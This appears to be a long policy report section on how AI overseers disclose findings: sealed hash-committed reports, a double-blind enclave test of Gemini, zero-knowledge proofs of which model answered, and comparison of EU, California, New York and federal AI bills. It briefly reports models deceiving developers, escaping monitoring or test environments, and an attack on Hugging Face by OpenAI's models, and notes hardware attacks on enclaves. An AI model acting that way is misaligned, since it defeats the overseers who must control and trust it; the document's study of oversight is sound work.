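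These figures don't mean that three quarters of American secrets are unjustified, because a small group of researchers files most of the appeals (LLRX, *Unlocking History*, 2024) and presumably chooses promising documents. A partial release may also add only a few lines. But the panel's members represent the departments that keep the secrets, so it is hardly biased towards openness. It disagrees with agencies so often that they shouldn't make the final decision about their own files.

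### How delayed disclosure fails

The panel is far too slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and was still over 1,200 in 2026. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records that the panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones. That cut the backlog by 24, and at that rate clearing it would take about 50 years.

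More than half of the pending appeals were filed because an agency missed a deadline. New procedures in August 2026 let the panel send these cases back to the agencies and track them, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Staff will also check that agencies apply the panel's rulings to similar documents, which could prevent some future appeals. The checks address a complaint in Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) that the panel's good example had not appreciably changed some agencies' practices. But sending a case back to an agency that has already ignored it for years may only add to the delay. Agencies are also short of staff. The number of full-time staff handling freedom-of-information requests at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year, according to OGIS's *Annual Report 2026 for FY 2025* (2026).

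Long delays remove much of the incentive to behave well. In August 2026, 54 years after J. Edgar Hoover's death, the panel released 38 documents from the files of one of his assistants at the FBI, in an appeal dating from 2008 (ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026) lists it among recent decisions). Suppose 10% of AI reviewers leave the profession each year. After two years, 81% of them would still be working and could suffer professionally for a bad review, but after 25 years only 7% would.

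Officials can also release only the parts that suit them. In 2003 President Bush allowed an aide to show a reporter passages from a classified intelligence estimate that supported his case for the Iraq war, while the rest stayed secret. Even investigators can't always get their own records released. The Public Interest Declassification Board complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that 17 interview transcripts and a summary of presidential briefings from the 9/11 Commission were still classified, against the Commission's wishes. The appeals panel released some 9/11 records in September 2026, for the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

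Secret findings can be released later only if the records survive. The CIA destroyed the interrogation tapes and, in 1973, most of its files on mind-control experiments. Poorly indexed records can be almost as inaccessible as destroyed ones, so the radiation committee recommended moving the most important collections to the National Archives and publishing declassified versions of secret indexes. An AI overseer should deposit a copy of each report with an archive that neither it nor the developer controls.

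### Release rules for AI findings

Some AI findings can be published almost at once. Anthropic published new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) because the attacks did not affect any systems in use. But detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could stay harmful for decades, since fixing the model that produced them doesn't change the biology. A single release date for all findings would therefore delay some unnecessarily and release others while they are still dangerous.

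| Finding | What reduces the danger | Possible release rule |
|---|---|---|
| A way round a model's safeguards | A repair that outsiders have checked, or the model's withdrawal | 90 days afterwards, or one year after discovery if that comes sooner |
| Test questions | Their replacement by new ones | When the tester stops using them |
| Research methods and rates of progress | Rivals catching up | Two years |
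| Detailed help with weapons | Possibly nothing | Publish the type of finding now, and review the details every five years |
| The reviewer's reasons, dissents and letters to the developer | The end of the release decision | One year, without dangerous technical details |

The reviewer's correspondence is probably the most useful record for judging whether the reviewer was honest. It would show whether the developer negotiated a finding down, as Citigroup did with its capital shortfall, and it doesn't have to contain anything an attacker could use.

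The one-year limit on safeguard flaws is harder to defend. Anthropic uses its models to find security flaws in open-source software and reports them to the software's maintainers. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of repairs for only 629, according to its vulnerability dashboard (Anthropic (2026)). If publication always waited for a repair, about seven in eight of these flaws would still be secret. A deadline puts pressure on those responsible for the repair, but it exposes users if it passes without one. For AI safeguards, the developer can usually withdraw the affected feature before the deadline. If the developer has published the model's underlying files, no repair will reach every copy, so the most dangerous flaws in such models should fall under the rule for weapons.

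An independent panel could extend the secrecy period, but it should have 60 days to rule. If it missed that deadline, most records would open automatically, so a backlog alone could not keep them secret. Records that could help someone build weapons should stay closed until the panel decides.

### Sealed reports with public fingerprints

A reviewer who knows that a report will open in two years might quietly rewrite it in the meantime. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would expose this. SHA-3-512, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 128 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. The method has three steps:

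1. The reviewer finishes the full report, adds a long random number and computes the fingerprint of the combined file.
2. The reviewer publishes the fingerprint, and outsiders save dated copies of it.
3. On the release date the reviewer publishes the file, and anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare the two.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing what the report says. Without it, if the report were a standard form with only "pass" or "fail" left blank, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of each version and see which one matched. To cheat, the reviewer would need two different reports with the same fingerprint, and finding them by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits. Someone might find a mathematical shortcut within 25 years, so a reviewer could publish fingerprints from two unrelated algorithms.

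Redactions complicate this, because a reader missing one page can't recompute the fingerprint of the whole file. The reviewer should fingerprint each section separately, with its own random number, and publish all the fingerprints. Readers could then check the released sections while the others stay sealed.

Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws by publishing their fingerprints in a ledger, which held 7,349 on November 2. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the public sees only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after reporting it and the software's name when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint, so an outsider who wants proof of a date needs an independent copy of the ledger.

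A matching fingerprint proves that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published, but not that the report was true or complete. A dishonest reviewer could publish fingerprints of two reports, one finding the model safe and the other finding it dangerous, and later release whichever looks better. To prevent this, each review should have one numbered entry, and the reviewer should have to release or account for the report behind every entry. A fingerprint can't be used to recover a lost report or compel anyone to release one, but the numbered entry would show that a report is missing.

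### When disclosure comes too late

The political scientist Tobias Gibson likes Colaresi's book but thinks Congress should examine the executive's actions when they happen. In Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), he also warns that adding overseers can backfire, because each may leave the work to the others. He quotes James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, as saying that the government would have avoided trouble over its phone records programme if it had explained it to the public from the start.

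Gibson's objection is even stronger for AI. The radiation committee could win compensation for families but could not undo the injections. Similarly, a report on a model that helped cause a pandemic would not help the people who died, and in the worst case nobody would survive to read it. A reviewer who thinks a disaster is very unlikely may also worry more about annoying the developer now than about a report that will be released in two years.

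Delayed disclosure is more useful for reviews that don't end in disaster. If the files on this year's models are published next year and show that testers didn't test for a dangerous capability, a legislature can replace the testers before a more dangerous model arrives. This only works if files from uneventful reviews are published too, and if the delay is short compared with the pace of AI development. Even then, publishing the files later can't stop the release of a model under review today, so someone with the power to stop it has to see the evidence beforehand.

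## The double-blind test of Gemini: checking without disclosing

Evaluators who test a model before its release often have to send their questions through the developer's ordinary service, where the developer can read them and may later train a model on them, perhaps by accident. Running the model on their own machines would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose. They also cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

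In August 2026 Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) announced a test in which Google could not see AVERI's questions and AVERI could not see Gemini's weights. AVERI is a nonprofit that has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on general sale for about a year, so no release decision depended on the test. AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

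### Hardware that its owner can't read

The tests ran in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. When the enclave starts, the chip makes a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops.

Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about which software the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip for signing these statements, and publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature is genuine. As each layer of software loads, the system records its hash, which serves as a fingerprint. The user sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed record, so that nobody can pass off an old record as new. The user then compares the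 fingerprints with those of the software they expected, and sends data only if the fingerprints match.

Attestation can't reveal a flaw or a back door in the software it identifies, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), so somebody still has to read the code.

That is awkward when the code is also secret, as Google's program for running Gemini is. Trask and colleagues solve this by breaking such a program down into elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. These operations are public and can't send anything over a network. Google can then black out parts of its program, as long as a software tool confirms that those parts use only operations on an approved list. AVERI could therefore safely approve the program without being able to read all of it.

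### The procedure

The full design has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the program that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives that party one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together, each can upload a mock version for the other to practise on.
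5. Each uploads its real material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code, including confirmation that the blacked-out parts follow the rules, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should receive it.

The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single Nvidia H100 chip and used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, which its staff graded. Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. MINT Research says AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

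| | Questions | Weights | Answers | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No | A confidential report |
| The public | Topics only | No | No | No |

Neither organisation published a safety score.

Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort. In 2024 Anthropic and the British institute had tried an earlier version using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, so neither side had confidential material at risk.

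### Google's place in the chain of trust

Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, but the report openly describes where the pilot fell short of the design. Gemini relied on some proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or hold all of it to the approved list. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but Google adds private signing keys when it builds each copy, so outsiders can't build a copy with the same fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

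An enclave is normally safe as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against the user. In this test, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model, so AVERI was relying partly on Google for assurance that Google wasn't observing the test.

Google also has physical control of its data centres. Nvidia does not claim to protect the H100 against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, let them forge attestations for Intel's TDX, which the pilot used to protect the machine's main memory.

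There is no sign that Google looked at the evaluators' questions, and risking a scandal over an old, small model would have been foolish. The temptation would be greater if the result decided whether a new flagship model could go on sale. For a test like that, the enclave should run in a data centre that belongs to neither side. Google might object to sending its weights there, but the enclave is supposed to keep them safe. If a developer doesn't trust an enclave in a neutral data centre to protect its weights, evaluators should hesitate to trust one in the developer's own building to protect their questions.

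### What AVERI could trust and the public couldn't

The pilot mainly benefited future tests. No model had been given the reserve questions before, so they would have been new to Gemini even if AVERI had sent them through Google's ordinary service. But Google would then have had a copy, and AVERI couldn't have been sure that reusing the questions would be a fair test.

The public gained much less from the test, because a captured reviewer could run it flawlessly and still grade the answers generously or keep a bad result quiet. People have to judge AVERI as they judge METR, mostly by its funding and track record. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI, and said AVERI took no compensation for the pilot. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free model usage from several, including Google DeepMind.

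Google had to take the grades on trust too. Like a party to a British closed hearing, it got the gist but not the evidence. If a grader had misread a harmless answer as dangerous, Google couldn't have pointed out the mistake. The evaluator could let the developer challenge a few grades by revealing the questions behind them, and then stop using those questions.

It would be better for the public to have a published program grade the answers inside the enclave, and to have the enclave sign the score along with fingerprints of the questions and the weights. The evaluator couldn't alter the score afterwards. But MLCommons lists noise from automatic grading as one of its own benchmark's weaknesses. Outsiders would be replacing human graders they have to trust with a program they can check but that sometimes grades answers incorrectly. Human graders could mark a random sample of the same answers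 to measure how often that happens.

Ordinary people may find such technical assurances persuasive. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* includes a study of more than 800 non-experts, who were more comfortable sharing data with an enclave system when outsiders had more opportunity to review it. Many misunderstood what this transparency meant, but an extra minute of explanation at least halved the misconceptions. Like the experiments on openness, the study can't show whether people would notice if a real system were badly run.

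### Proving which model answered

Attestation also doesn't show that the weights a developer uploads are the ones its customers use. The developer could submit a more cautious version of the model, or replace the public one a week later. An evaluator could send harmless questions to both and compare the answers, but a small difference between the models might not show up.

Cryptographers have a more direct method, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green one, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct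 answers, Ben can be nearly certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

A company can do something similar with a model. It first publishes a commitment, a short file that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then supply a proof with each answer that the answer came from those weights. These proofs usually replace Ben's random choices with numbers computed from the proof itself, so anyone can check them later.

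Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. Earlier proofs ran thousands of times slower than the models, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) put FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

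That is far too slow for proving every conversation with a popular chatbot, but it may be fast enough for an evaluation. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A test with 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours to prove. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and an ordinary server could check them in less than five hours. Preparing the commitment takes another 39 minutes, but this is done only once per model.

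An auditor could also ask for proofs of a random sample of the answers customers have already received. If a company secretly used a different model for 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for it. The company would have to record a fingerprint of every answer when sending it, so that it couldn't substitute a new answer after the auditor asked for proof.

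FlashProve has limits besides speed. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, not on Claude. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol secure and to build a reference program for checking proofs. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

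FlashProve couldn't have replaced the enclave in AVERI's test either, because the company would see the questions when it ran its model on them to produce the proofs. Its advantage is that it doesn't require trust in a chip maker or a cloud company. The two methods could work together if the enclave confirmed that the tested weights matched the public commitment.

Arms control experts had already faced the problem of inspecting something they weren't allowed to see. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, which the warhead's owner has secretly loaded with counts. The owner chooses these counts so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total, say, 1,000. Where a real warhead would let 300 neutrons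 through, the owner loads 700. The inspectors then see 1,000 everywhere, apart from random noise, and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake that lets 500 through at that point gives 1,200. To stop the owner from loading false counts to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the object and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

The method proves only that the object matches the reference. FlashProve has the same limit, since proof that an answer came from a particular model is not reassuring if nobody tested that model properly.

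### Questions for people

| Claim | What can establish it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't see the questions | An enclave | Uninspected code, or a physical attack |
| This program ran on these questions | Attestation | A flaw in the program |
| This answer came from this model | A zero-knowledge proof | Poor testing of the model |
| The test covered the important dangers | Expert judgment | The experts' blind spots |
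| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by an accountable official | The official's priorities |

MLCommons warns users of its AILuminate benchmark that "performing well on the benchmark does not mean that your model is safe". The benchmark tests how a model responds to written prompts, so a model that refuses to help build a bomb but deceives its developer during a long programming task could still get an excellent score. METR found the gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its speed-up by comparing two documents, and testing in an enclave would not have revealed it.

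Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether they were any good. If AVERI published a random tenth of them after each test and wrote replacements, other scientists could look for gaps and trick questions. Developers would learn something about the style of the remaining questions, but that seems acceptable.

Even a perfect set of questions would not settle whether to approve a model. Suppose an enclave signed a result showing that the model gave harmful answers to 2% of the questions. Those answers might all be crude insults, or one might be a workable recipe for a pathogen. An official who approved the model would still have to explain why 2% was low enough.

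## What AI laws, bills and proposals would make overseers publish

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and so has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed several more. These laws and bills mostly require developers to publish information. The officials who review developers' submissions have far fewer duties to tell the public what they found.

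These laws, bills and proposals are easiest to compare on five questions: who sees the secret material, who chooses the reviewer, what the public gets, who can contest a redaction, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

### Europe's private reports

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

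Most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though Meta refused to sign it. A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report on each new model, with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. It has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

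Signatories normally choose their own outside evaluators. They don't need one if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search and can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act doesn't require it to publish the findings, and its officials have to protect trade secrets.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons, and the Office may then demand documents or test the model. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the alert, so the panel could warn about a model and get no response without anyone outside knowing. Publishing a yearly count of alerts, with a line on what the Office did about each, would fix most of this problem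 at almost no risk.

People in the EU can ask the Commission for an unpublished document and go to court if it refuses. But the Commission can cite commercial interests or a continuing investigation as grounds for refusal, and a lawsuit can take years, so a request will rarely produce a Model Report while the model still matters.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The report must also disclose how much outsiders were involved in the assessments, but the law doesn't require developers to involve any.

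A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The company under review therefore writes the redaction statement, whereas in Anthropic's case METR wrote it. Readers have no procedure for challenging a redaction they think is excessive. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

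Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The public-records law doesn't apply to these summaries. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents that combines the cases and removes the companies' names. Few companies are covered, and readers won't be able to tell whether the incidents happened at several companies or only one.

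SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also keeps some events out of public view. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the law didn't require developers to report the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most of its incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers can fall outside all of them.

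New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much of California's text but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Repeat offenders face fines of up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will administer the act. The department's staff therefore know how to handle confidential findings, but bank supervisors do not usually publish them.

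In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York has already borrowed from California's law, which is an early sign of that influence, and parts of the federal bills also look similar to it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules on publication of any federal bill. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and Representative Lori Trahan, who had led it with him, produced a revised version in November. The details here come from the July text.

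A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private reviewer with a government licence. The developer would choose its IVO from those licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The IVO could demand unredacted records and interview staff. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk, including risk from models used only internally.

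The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is good drafting because it prevents the developer from negotiating a finding down before officials see it, as Citigroup did with its capital shortfall. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why. The report must also include any limits the developer placed on the IVO's access.

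The IVO would also have a reason to report bad news. It would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. A captured IVO that cleared every model would therefore risk its licence each time. But this deters an IVO only if it expects faults to come to light eventually, and a developer could still look for the most lenient IVO on the list. Congress's auditors would have to report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

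Other parts of the bill are weaker:

- Only officials can dispute a redaction. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review, which the Under Secretary must finish within 30 days. Journalists and scientists can't ask.
- Reports that the Under Secretary receives under the IVO rules are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, with no end date. Requests under that law eventually produced JASON's report on the crickets and its nuclear study of 1967.
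- Developers and IVOs need keep the unredacted IVO reports for only five years. After that they could destroy them, and there would be nothing left to release.
- Two clauses on a separate yearly audit seem to conflict. One gives officials a redacted copy, and another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

The bill's standard is also strange for a private reviewer to apply. Risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but weighing a new medicine against a small chance of a massacre is a political decision. An IVO, which voters couldn't dismiss, would make that decision every six months.

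The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a developer that refused to publish a report for a year could owe $365 million. The bill also forbids developers to knowingly "convey a false impression" in the report that accompanies a new model, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. A sentence like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", written when its private estimate was just below two, would test that clause if it appeared in such a report.

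| | EU Act and Code | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secret material? | The AI Office and any experts it appoints | State officials see some summaries and incident reports | The IVO, the Under Secretary and the attorney general |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Usually the developer, but the AI Office can run its own tests | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from a licensed list |
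| What does the public get? | A summary, where necessary | The developer's framework and model reports | The IVO's report, redacted, and a summary |
| Who can contest a redaction? | Anyone can request a document and sue, with poor odds | The public has no procedure | Federal and participating state officials |
| What follows a breach? | Up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat in New York | Up to $1 million a day |

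A wider definition of an incident would help officials more than the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably count. But the report is confidential, and the Under Secretary would give Congress anonymised totals starting in 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier federal draft, from June, also dropped the requirement of actual harm but omitted cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so the same event could be reportable under one text but not the other.

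### Rival federal proposals

By early December, Congress had two stronger bills before it alongside Trahan's revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In July, a supporter had praised the original FRONTIER Act for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases.

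Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verification organisations. In September, Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies to report risks and ensure transparency (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

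The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including internal use. The companies wouldn't choose or pay their reviewer, which would remove the main reason to suspect it of leniency. But the government would control the findings, and in 2026 the American government stopped publishing its own assessments and refused to release its rules. An embedded official who can't publish would tell the public less than METR did. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

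Requiring approval before release gives a confidential reviewer much more influence than a report every six months does. The release is also a public event, so the law could require an explanation at that point. Under a licensing system, each approval could come with a statement of what the testers examined and which faults the developer had repaired.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

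He is probably right. In June, officials needed only a letter to take Anthropic's models away from customers within ninety minutes, and proving an imminent catastrophe to a judge would be far harder. But the part about courts has some merit, because a judge would have seen the government's evidence and could have written an opinion. A lower standard of proof, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards, would keep that benefit and still let officials act. Unlicensed evaluators are harder to defend, because a developer could hire almost anybody. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

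The White House may get auditors into AI companies before Congress passes anything. Its SI Force, a body concerned with superintelligence, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Whether the public learns anything from these audits will depend largely on the contracts. METR could describe what Anthropic redacted only because their terms allowed it, and an auditor hired hurriedly to meet the deadline may not insist on the same right.

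### What an auditor could have noticed

A public report is more useful if readers know how hard it would have been to fool the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit carry one of four AI Assurance Levels:

1. AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a minimum for frontier AI.
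2. AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to take the company's word. The auditor looks at the whole company, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. The leading developers should aim for this soon.
3. AAL-3 continues in that direction, with the auditor taking fewer of the company's claims for granted across its systems and procedures. Auditors can't yet do this.
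4. AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. This isn't feasible yet either.

No auditor today can promise that a determined developer didn't deceive them. This limit is worth stating at the top of every favorable audit report, and publishing the audit's level would be a concise way to do it. The levels could also mislead. A company might advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety rating, although it describes how thorough the audit was, and even a dangerous model could be audited very thoroughly.

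Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or redacted version. The reports would follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if they stopped being true. The paper also calls for cooling-off periods between jobs in auditing and industry, and for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several of its authors work for organisations that review AI companies, including METR and AVERI, so they have an interest in more auditing, although their proposals on independence would also constrain those organisations.

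Goyal and colleagues show in an experiment that auditors need more than access. They varied how much of a model's interior an auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask, and the size of the small neural network the auditor trained to analyse the answers, then measured success at three tasks.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More questions and a larger network helped more than looking inside the model. In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer who cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Seeing inside the model was decisive, and the layers nearest its input helped most. In the third, the auditor had to catch language models lying. Access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access didn't always help with new kinds of lies.

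Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers they had trained themselves for the first two tasks and four language models far from the frontier for the third, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to an investigation at OpenAI or Anthropic. But more queries or computing could sometimes make up for a company's refusal to open up its model, though apparently not when the task was detecting a cheating developer. A summary should therefore state how much access to the model, how many queries and how much computing the auditor had, rather than just say that the auditor had "extensive access".

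The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives an example of such a disclosure. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Readers who know these limits can guess what kinds of evidence the investigators might have missed.

### One failed test under three laws

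Suppose an outside evaluator gets a new model to write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. The developer adds a filter to block such requests, and the evaluator spends two weeks trying to get past it and fails. How much the public hears about this depends on where the developer has to report it.

In California, the developer would publish its report when it released the model, and the report would have to summarise the risk assessments and their results. A candid developer would include the failed test, but another could describe only the repaired model, reasoning that nobody ever used the version that failed. It's unclear whether leaving out the failure would break the law. Nobody was hurt, so the developer wouldn't have to report an incident, and the state might never learn of the failure. The public would read that outside experts had taken part and that the model met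 the company's standards.

European officials would probably learn more. Under the Code, the Model Report should come with the outside evaluator's report, if confidentiality terms allow. The AI Office could then ask how the filter worked or test it. The public would get at most a general description of the results and safeguards, so a reader in Paris would know about as much as one in Los Angeles.

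The FRONTIER Act would do better, at least at first. Suppose the IVO finds the same fault in a model already on sale and reports it on March 1.

| Deadline | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary | Nothing |
| March 15 | The developer describes its repair to the IVO | Nothing |
| March 22 | The IVO gives its opinion of the repair | Nothing |
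| March 31 | The developer publishes the redacted report | That the model failed, and what kind of material is missing |
| September 1 | The IVO submits its next regular report | Nothing |
| October 1 | The developer publishes that report | Probably whether the repair worked |

The developer has to send the IVO's opinion of the repair to the Under Secretary but doesn't have to publish it. People could therefore know for six months that the model had helped attack water plants without knowing whether an independent reviewer thought the problem was fixed.

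If the IVO finds a way around the filter in May, it must send a supplemental report within seven days because its earlier conclusion no longer holds. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the public might keep relying until October on an assurance the IVO withdrew in May.

An amendment could fix this without helping attackers. The developer would have to announce within a day or two that the earlier finding no longer applied, and publish the supplemental report after repairing the fault or after a fixed period. Brundage and colleagues' expiring findings would have much the same effect.

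The March report could also contain little information. One permitted ground for redaction is protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might cover everything about the filter. The description of the redactions would show that information about a safeguard was missing. To judge the report as investors judged the bank stress tests, readers would also need a pass mark set before the test, but the bill calls only for a general judgment about benefits and risks.

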